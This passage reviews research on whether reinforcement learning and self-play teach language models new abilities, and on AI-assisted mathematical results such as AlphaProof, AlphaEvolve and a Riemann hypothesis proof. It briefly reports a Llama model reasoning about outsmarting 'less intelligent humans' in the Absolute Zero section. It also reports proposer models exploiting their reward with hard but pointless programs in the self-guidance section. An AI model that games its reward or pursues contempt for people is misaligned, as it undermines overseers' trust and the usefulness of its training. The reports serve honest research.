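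So the base model could do most of the work and was missing only a small number of decisions. Two of their other results show, though, that training did more than sharpen what the base model already rated likely. When they sampled from the base model in a way that strongly favours its likeliest answers, scores rose by two to four points on an easier test and not at all on AIME. When they inserted the token the base model rated most likely at the places where the models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the useful decisions weren't the ones it already favoured.

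With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model had lost this advantage, apparently because training reduced the variety of its answers more than its accuracy required. The mixture is too slow for everyday use because both models have to run at every token.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found something similar with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights. After 200 steps, 5% of the tokens accounted for half of the total change in the model's token probabilities, and these were mainly tokens where the original model had been least certain. On 30 problems with 64 attempts each, the original model solved 20 and the trained one 19. Verma takes this as a decisive sign that training sharpens existing abilities and doesn't add new ones, and cancelled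 a longer run because of it. A difference of one problem is too small to show that training did harm. It is more informative that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the original had failed. However, 200 steps is a short run, and Verma says that the ProRL method remains untested in this setup.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found a difference between short and long training. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts, which is not very surprising because its attempts were right 23.5% of the time on average. It had been marked wrong before training based only on its single most likely answer. In a longer run, 2,000 more steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when correct answers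 in the wrong format were counted. That scoring matters because much of the early gain had come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in more than their conclusions:

| Source | Starting model | Training | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly 7 to 32 billion weights | 150 to 450 steps in the controlled runs | Mathematics, code, pictures; up to 1,024 attempts | Base model usually ahead at many attempts |
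| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion, distilled from R1 | Prolonged, on many kinds of task | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions | Higher scores in all five |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | 100 steps on single-step problems | Invented algebra, 2 to 5 steps | Solves longer problems |
| Cai and colleagues | 7 or 8 billion | Three rounds with a few teacher solutions | AIME and MATH500; 256 attempts | Pass@256 up 9.8 points |
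| Verma | 14 billion | 200 steps | 30 mathematics problems; 64 attempts | 20 solved before, 19 after |
| *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* | 1.5 billion | Short run, plus 2,000 steps in a longer one | Grade-school problems; 64 attempts | Early gains within the base model's reach; modest later gain |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | 4 billion | 460 steps | 120 AIME problems; up to 256 attempts | A few borrowed decisions give most of the gain |

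The choice of problems probably matters most. Qwen models are pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so their base versions have already learned most of the methods that competition problems need. That leaves little to discover, and reinforcement learning mostly makes the models more reliable. The algebra invented by Wang and colleagues leaves more to discover, because nobody has written about it and long problems are almost impossible for the model at first.

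The length of training and the variety of tasks also matter, though nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Going through the same 2,000 problems dozens of times can lead a model to memorise them, and more steps of this kind made results worse in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Longer training does seem to help when it covers a broad mix of tasks.

Finally, the two camps partly mean different things by "ability". If a model has an ability whenever it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, RLVR has added rather little in most of these experiments. But we wouldn't normally say that a student who gets one answer in a thousand right can do algebra. For most uses, going from one in a thousand to one in two is the improvement that matters, especially where there is no verifier to pick out the one good answer. The once-in-a-thousand definition is relevant to whether a system can keep improving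 from its own experience, because a model that only gets more reliable at what it could already do will eventually run out of things to improve.

### Do small models tell us about frontier systems?

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights and a few hundred steps of training. R1-Zero was more than 20 times larger than the largest of them and generated over ten times as many answers in training as Yue and colleagues' 450-step model. A larger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so it has more successes to learn from. That could make reinforcement learning more productive at scale, but it also means that the base model could already do more of what the trained model can do.

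R1-Zero's score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave it new abilities or sharpened old ones. It solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but a base model with 7 billion weights solved 77% of the same problems when given many attempts. R1-Zero's base model is much larger, so it could well have found nearly all of R1-Zero's solutions with as many tries. Anyone with enough computing power could check, because DeepSeek has released the weights of R1-Zero and its base model. Outsiders can't run this comparison for most leading commercial systems, because they have no access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

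The small experiments also leave out training through repeated interaction with an environment, which may matter more. In nearly all of them, the model writes one answer and gets one score. It can't run its code, see the error and try again within the same attempt. Yue and colleagues, citing Silver and Sutton's essay, suggest that such interaction could give models experience that their pretraining doesn't contain. The results from Yue and colleagues are a fair criticism of RLVR as most people practised it in 2025, but much weaker evidence about agents that learn from long sessions of acting and observing.

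Even with single answers, the choice of problems limits what a model can learn. It needs a steady supply of problems that it can solve sometimes but not always, and that supply shrinks as the model improves. People can write more problems, or the model can try to make its own.

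## Can a language model improve by setting its own problems?

Self-play gives a chess program new challenges automatically, but somebody has to keep writing new problems for a language model. Several research groups have tried giving that job to the model itself. The model writes problems as the "proposer" and tries to solve them as the "solver".

The model also needs a way to tell whether an answer is right and whether a problem is worth practising on. Early programs of this kind left much of this judgement to people. EURISKO, from the 1980s, invented and revised its own rules of thumb. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

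### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the programming language Python as the verifier. Every problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that sorts a list and keeps every second number, starting with the first, turns the input 5, 2, 9, 4 into the output 2, 5. The model practises three types of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
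- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Several answers may work, so Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests its program on other inputs, so memorising the examples isn't enough.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails, uses a banned package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task. The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer, so it can set tasks it can't reliably solve.

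The solver then makes several attempts. If s is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight tries, 0.25 if it succeeds in six, and nothing if it succeeds in none or all eight. A single success gives the highest reward, 0.875, but the solver will often fail all eight tries on a problem that hard. If the solver's chance of success on each try is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The proposer therefore does best with problems where p is about 26%, which give an average reward of about 0.65. When p is only 2%, the average is about 0.13.

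The same weights play both roles, and reinforcement learning updates them using the rewards from both.

### What did it achieve with "zero data"?

Zhao and colleagues tested models with 7 billion weights on standard programming and mathematics problems. Their table includes models that other researchers had trained on collected problems, from the same two starting points:

| Starting model | Training problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
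|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | No further training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57,000 collected mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | No further training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beat the previous best model by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the ordinary Qwen model, training on collected problems scored 1.8 points higher. So self-made problems were roughly as useful as collected ones, which is still impressive for a method that needs no one to write problems.

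The gains in mathematics are more surprising because the model practised only on code, but they may partly come from abilities the starting model already had. A Llama model that started out much weaker at mathematics gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 from a method that used collected problems.

"Zero data" means the reinforcement learning used no problems or answers from people, but the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three task types, wrote the instructions for both roles and supplied one example program, which returns its input. They say the model could have started without it. People still need to supervise the training. While reasoning about a task, the Llama model once wrote that the aim was to outsmart other machines and "less intelligent humans".

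### R-Zero and the majority vote

Most questions can't be turned into a Python program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore designed *R-Zero* to work without an outside verifier. Its proposer and solver are separate copies of one base model. The proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

In each round, the researchers first train the proposer and then have it write 8,000 questions. They keep those where between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and train the solver to give that answer. The proposer's reward also depends on agreement. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

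reward = 1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. An even split earns 1, while nine matching answers out of ten earn only 0.2.

This reward conflicts with marking answers by majority vote, because the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is very unsure, which is also when the majority is least reliable. Suppose five of the ten answers are 42, three are 36 and two are something else. If 36 is right, training will still reward 42, and 42 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. Checking answers by running Python, by contrast, is just as reliable for hard programs as for easy ones.

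The marking became less accurate as the questions got harder. In samples from a model with 4 billion weights, GPT-4o judged 79% of the majority answers correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Gemini checked other samples and judged 71% and 49% correct.

The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 49 after three rounds, or 45 training steps, and then fell to 46.5 by step 60. Wrong answers in the training set can't fully explain the decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after the first round, when 71% of its majority answers were right, but the larger model kept improving until only about half of its majority answers were right.

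Even so, R-Zero was useful while the improvement lasted. The same 4-billion-weight model scored 49.0 after training on human-labelled problems, about the same as after R-Zero alone, and 51.3 after R-Zero followed by the human-labelled problems. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero also did better than Absolute Zero on mathematics, by at least 2.6 points for this model and by one point for a model twice the size. This doesn't show that voting is a better verifier than Python, because R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code.

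Other researchers have used the same kind of vote for questions about pictures. *V-Zero* (2026) keeps questions where the most common answer gets 30% to 80% of the votes, on the grounds that a lower share suggests an error and a higher one leaves little to learn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is, not whether the problem would teach it anything about using tools. A question can also split the vote because it is badly worded rather than hard.

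### SPADE and games that the model writes

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole environments, each a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to the solver's actions and awards points. A simple example would be a word-guessing game that reports after each guess which letters are in the right place.

The proposer also writes a hint, which may explain the main idea but must not reveal the answer. The solver plays some games with the hint and some without, and the gap in its average score is the main idea behind the proposer's reward:

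regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one game, the solver had to work out the settings of an audio system. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, so the regret was 0.35. If a game is too easy, the solver wins with or without the hint, and if it is impossible, the hint doesn't help, so both have a regret near zero. Regret makes up 40% of the reward. The other 60% favours games that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time without the hint.

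Python is a weaker verifier here than in Absolute Zero, because the model also writes the rules for winning. If a bug awards points for the wrong move, Python will still run the rules as written. Liu and colleagues check that each program runs. The hints give some further protection, since a sensible hint is unlikely to help in a game that awards points at random.

The largest model, with 30 billion weights, averaged 58.3 over eight tests after training, up from 50.2. Training on a fixed set of 400 environments that people had designed gave an average of 53.0. Most of the improvement came on program-generated puzzles, including logic and algorithm problems, which are fairly similar to the games the model had practised on. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each. A separate version, in which the proposer wrote tasks that require software tools, raised the score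 on one test of such tasks from 62.0 to 75.9.

SPADE is less self-contained than the other two methods because its proposer reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science before writing a game. The proposer also sees earlier games that had high regret. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the best average was only 53.5, and the proposer began to repeat itself, at one point writing the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of variety, 100 games written without the documents were as varied as about four completely different games, compared with 68 when the proposer had the documents.

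The benefit of training the proposer is less clear. In Absolute Zero, leaving it untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points, and *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) skips this training and uses the solver's results to choose between rewritten tasks. SPADE's average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's, when Liu and colleagues stopped training the proposer. But they also removed its memory of earlier games at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

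### Can a closed loop create information?

A model can learn even if nothing enters the loop from outside, because computation can work out the consequences of known rules, though it can't supply facts about the world. The same reasoning answers the objection to AlphaZero based on the data processing inequality.

Suppose the proposer asks how high a particular river rose yesterday. The solver could give the same answer ten times without having any information about the river. Training on that agreement would make the solver more confident in its guess, but no more accurate.

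Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time, so its problems involve only the consequences of known rules. Python provides the results of calculations that the model could not reliably do by itself, but it adds no facts about the world.

R-Zero lacks even that, so the source of its improvement is less obvious. It probably comes from extra computation. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the majority is often right when a single answer is wrong. The model is then trained to give the majority answer at the first attempt, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search. But R-Zero has no game results to correct it, and the model can learn nothing more from the vote once all ten answers agree.

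In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver can use a search tool to learn facts that neither knew, although somebody had already written them down. An environment can also supply facts that nobody gave the agent. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left AI agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task. The agents stacked blocks, threw things and kept notes on what happened. Afterwards they generally did better than agents new to the island on goals such as building a tall tower, and some had found a technique that the island's designers didn't know was possible. Their weights never changed, but deleting their notes on a technique made them worse at the goal that needed it.

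The self-play systems may have given their models new abilities, but they haven't yet been shown to produce results new to humanity, because the tests use problems with known answers. The main scores of Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPADE also measure single attempts, so they don't show whether the starting models could have solved the same problems with many tries.

### Does training on its own output ruin a model?

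A related worry is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a certain bird, and a model writes 100 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn about the bird from this data, and neither can the models after it.

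Small errors also build up. Imagine that each model only has to estimate an average from n examples, which vary with variance σ². The first model learns from real data, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. If each later model learns only from its predecessor's output, every generation adds the same amount again:

error after k generations = k × σ²/n

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large. But suppose the real data and all the earlier output stay in the training set. Each new batch then makes up a smaller share of the whole, and the error is

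(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ²/n

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. In this simple case, collapse comes from replacing the real data, and not merely from using synthetic data.

Keeping the real data limits the damage but doesn't make the model better than the first one. To improve, a model needs something to separate good output from bad, as the verifiers did in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. R-Zero has neither protection, because it trains each round on newly written questions and marks the answers by its own vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that a form of model collapse may partly explain its decline. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the proposer a few human examples and mixing some human problems into the training.

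Checking the answers is not enough, however, because it doesn't make the proposer write varied problems. Python ran every one of SPADE's games, but without the documents the proposer still ended up writing the same maze again and again.

### How long does the improvement last?

| System | How it checks answers | What comes from outside | How long it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Majority of ten answers | Nothing after pretraining | 45 steps for the 4-billion-weight model, then a fall |
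| Absolute Zero | Python | Results of calculations | More than 200 steps for the 7- and 14-billion-weight models; the 3-billion-weight model levelled off |
| SPADE | Rules written by the model and run by Python | Results of calculations and 15,000 documents | Gains still present late in a 400-step run |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean, a proof checker | Lean's verdicts and a set of target problems | 200 rounds |

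The steps and rounds differ in size, so the last column doesn't give an exact ranking. All of these runs are short compared with training runs for board games. SPADE normally replaced its 24 games every four steps, or about 2,400 games in a full run, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues think that earlier methods stopped improving because the proposer learned to exploit its reward. For example, a long program full of pointless steps could earn a high reward in a system like Absolute Zero because it is hard to follow, but the model learns very little from solving it. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives the model a third role, a guide, which scores each new problem on how natural it is and how relevant to target problems that the model hasn't solved yet. *J-Zero* (2026) also adds a third role,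 a judge, which trains along with the other two.

With the guide, self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method was expected to plateau. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts at each. The comparison probably favours the smaller model, which had spent those rounds practising for the target problems. Still, this is the best evidence so far that self-play with language models can keep working long past the first few dozen steps, at least where a proof checker marks the answers and people have chosen the target problems.

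## Have systems that learn from checked attempts discovered anything people did not know?

Since 2025, AI systems have produced proofs and algorithms that seem to be new. Programs checked most of these results, but people contributed to all of them, and it is often unclear how much the systems had learned from their own attempts.

| Result | What people supplied | What the system produced | What checked it | Who confirmed it |
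|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs (2024) | Human proofs to start from; the contest problems in formal language | Three proofs | Lean, a proof checker | Two mathematicians, who marked them by the contest's rules |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication (2025) | Instructions, a starting program and a scoring program | A method with 48 multiplications | The scoring program | Mathematicians who then adapted the method |
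| DiscoRL's learning rule (2025) | Games and the design of the networks | A rule for training agents | Scores in the games | Reviewers for *Nature* |
| GPT-6 Astra's Erdős solutions (2026) | Formal statements and a library of papers | Five proofs or disproofs | Lean | Epoch AI, which ran the test |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (October 2026) | Prompts, and probably most of the problems | 722 manuscripts | Lean, for about 42% of the main results | Nobody yet, for most of them |
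| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | A strategy and earlier mathematics | The decisive later steps | Lean and several other checkers | The Lean and Mathlib organisations and independent mathematicians |

### AlphaProof

The best-documented of these systems is AlphaProof, the DeepMind theorem prover that Silver and Sutton use as an example. It works in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean lists the known facts, a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal, which is to show that a + b is twice some whole number. The user enters commands called tactics. One tactic supplies m + n as the whole number, which changes the goal to a + b = 2(m + n), and another finishes the proof by algebra. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply.

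AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the resulting goals are, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both to look ahead. There is no opponent, but when a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

AlphaProof's network started as a language model and learned first from human proofs. To generate a hundred million proofs of its own, it needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A second model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). Many translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement, and AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it. Each proof that Lean accepted became training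 data, which improved the network's suggestions for the next search.

When a problem is very hard, every attempt can fail, which leaves the network nothing to learn from, as happens with RLVR. AlphaProof deals with this by training on variants of the problem. For instance, if the original is about all whole numbers, a variant might be about only even ones. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and their proofs may contain a step that the original needs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as a separate round of reinforcement learning, in which the problem and its variants replace the 80 million general statements.

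At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. However, they worked under easier conditions than the students. According to Google DeepMind (2024), people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

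The problems were new that summer, so AlphaProof is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But whoever sets an Olympiad problem already has a solution, so AlphaProof did not prove anything people had not already proved. Engineer News (2026) reports that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Those results would be new to people, but Engineer News is a minor website and therefore weak evidence for such a large claim.

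### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Suppose the problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. People write instructions, a simple program that places the circles badly, and an evaluator that rejects overlapping circles and adds up the radii. A language model then reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes. The evaluator scores each new program, and the best join the pool from which the model gets its next examples. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the selection preserves variety so that the pool doesn't converge on one idea too early.

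The model's weights stay the same throughout. AlphaEvolve stores its experience, meaning its attempts and the evaluator's responses, in the pool of programs. If someone deleted the pool, the model would start the next run with nothing learned from the last one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

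One multiplication sounds trivial, but large matrices consist of blocks too, so the saving compounds. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks, and the new method needs

48⁵/49⁵ ≈ 0.90

times as many multiplications, or about 10% fewer. Methods with only 46 already existed, but they work only when the order of the factors doesn't matter, which isn't true of blocks.

In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted the method into one that also takes 48 multiplications but doesn't need complex numbers, which makes it more useful for ordinary matrices. Their work is also good evidence that the original method was correct. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor is in some ways the better example of learning from experience, because it treated the search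 as a game and trained its network on the results, much as AlphaZero did.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), covered 67 problems and also found mostly rediscoveries and some improvements. These improvements are new to humanity, but others may soon surpass them. Robert Gerbicz took only weeks to beat AlphaEvolve's record on a problem about sums and differences of sets of numbers. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on DeepMind's models.

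The short list of human inputs also understates how much work people do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints they had forgotten to state and which scoring rules led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the evaluator checks only roughly whether circles overlap, for example, the search may settle on circles that overlap slightly. Someone has to notice this and rewrite the evaluator. By the time the system produces the final program, people have often learned a lot about the problem and put that knowledge into the score.

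### A learning rule that no person designed

People have designed nearly all the rules by which agents learn, including those of AlphaZero and GRPO. Lehman (2025) points out in a *Nature* commentary that machine learning relies less and less on human expertise in other respects, but that people still design most of the algorithms. With DiscoRL, DeepMind tried to learn the rule itself from experience.

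In this method, a population of agents plays video games, and after each stretch of play a separate network, called the rule, determines how each agent should change its policy and its predictions. The researchers then adjust the rule's weights so that agents trained with it collect more reward. They leave open what some of the predictions should be about. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found that, under the learned rule, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and others anticipated how uncertain the agent's choices would soon be.

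On Atari games, a rule called Disco57 scored higher than any rule that people had designed. Its average score was 13.86, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, according to davidlxu's notes on the paper (2026). Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human games tester. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 1,100, an agent with a score of 13.86 has earned 13,960 points.

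Disco57 also worked well on several games that it was not developed on, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. These results are more convincing than its Atari results, because it was developed on those same Atari games. A version developed on 103 environments did even better.

People did not know this rule before, and it performs better on this benchmark than the rules they have designed. The agents did not start from human text, which makes this an unusually clear case of learning from experience. People still built the games and the networks, and chose the method for adjusting the rule. The discovery is a set of weights rather than a written formula, so other researchers can use it without fully understanding why it works.

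### How often does a frontier model solve an open problem?

Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main online list of Erdős problems, chose the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* for their importance and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal. He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of that standard before August 2026.

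In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They could use Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 older papers, but not the internet. Four models solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), at costs of $218 and $247.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets:

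| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Including failed attempts, these five solutions cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. A further 172 attempts at other problems produced nothing. But Astra tried most of those problems only two to five times, and if it has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. It may therefore be able to solve some of them.

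The tested models' training data ended by June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems, so Astra can't have memorised the answers. Its five solutions are strong evidence that it found results nobody knew. During each attempt, Astra could submit proofs to Lean, read the errors and try again, so it got feedback from an environment even though its weights didn't change.

The requirement for a formal proof probably makes the scores too low. An OpenAI model's earlier result on unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model could find the right idea for one of the 68 problems but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising the proof.

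*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They cover 372 groups of related results in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

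Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a reliable success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and that a single group can include several results. OpenAI hasn't listed the problems the model failed on, though Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to.

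Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean check.

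Human review is slow because many of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop". One paper offers a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says the result has simplified his work, but he doubts that anyone understands the proof. Nobody had yet finished checking it, according to 72news.ru (2026), which relayed a report by the *Financial Times*.

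The release probably contains many new results, given the Lean checks and the number of listed open problems solved. The exact number of new results is unknown because specialists still have to search the literature for earlier solutions.

### When a valid proof proves something else

Lean also can't check whether the statement at the top of a file is the one people care about. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two proofs didn't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different route from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Readers who trusted the paper because of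 the Lean check were therefore relying on an argument that had not been checked in Lean.

In October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the released proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly rules out unless the solver also proves further properties. If so, that part of the prize problem remains open even if the proof is valid.

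### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important result, and one of the most carefully checked, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and had found it with an internal version of Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper.

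Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified both the proof and the statement. They used several independent proof checkers, so that a bug in one was unlikely to matter (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. The shorter version passed six checkers (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

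People have taken longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's own guide runs to 265 pages and still relies on the Lean code to justify important steps. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the main argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The proof also establishes a claim in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the same function has no zeros in a certain region. The full hypothesis implies this claim, so it is true even if the manuscript contains a mistake.

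Alpöge has described in unusual detail what he and Claude each did. He began with a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Part of that method relies on calculus and doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he thought of a replacement, a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

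Claude and Alpöge made this discovery jointly, and it is not known whether either could have made it alone. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London considers it largely a victory for human mathematics, because the proof depends on structures that people built.

### Who or what gets the credit?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, *The New York Times* reported. If those findings already contained the main idea, Claude's contribution may have been small. If they were mostly unexplained observations, working out what they meant could have been a real discovery. Dated laboratory notes and the full record of the exchanges with Claude would help establish what Claude contributed.

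In a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Such disputes are about whether a particular person's unpublished work reached the system shortly before the discovery.

Even with a complete record of the conversation, it would be hard to tell how much of a model's success came from experience. Besides human papers and textbooks, its training data may have included worked solutions by hired experts, people's ratings and its own checked attempts. Any of these could have taught it the decisive step. Unless the developers publish what the training included and in what proportions, outsiders can't tell whether the model discovered a technique by trial and error or learned it from human writing.

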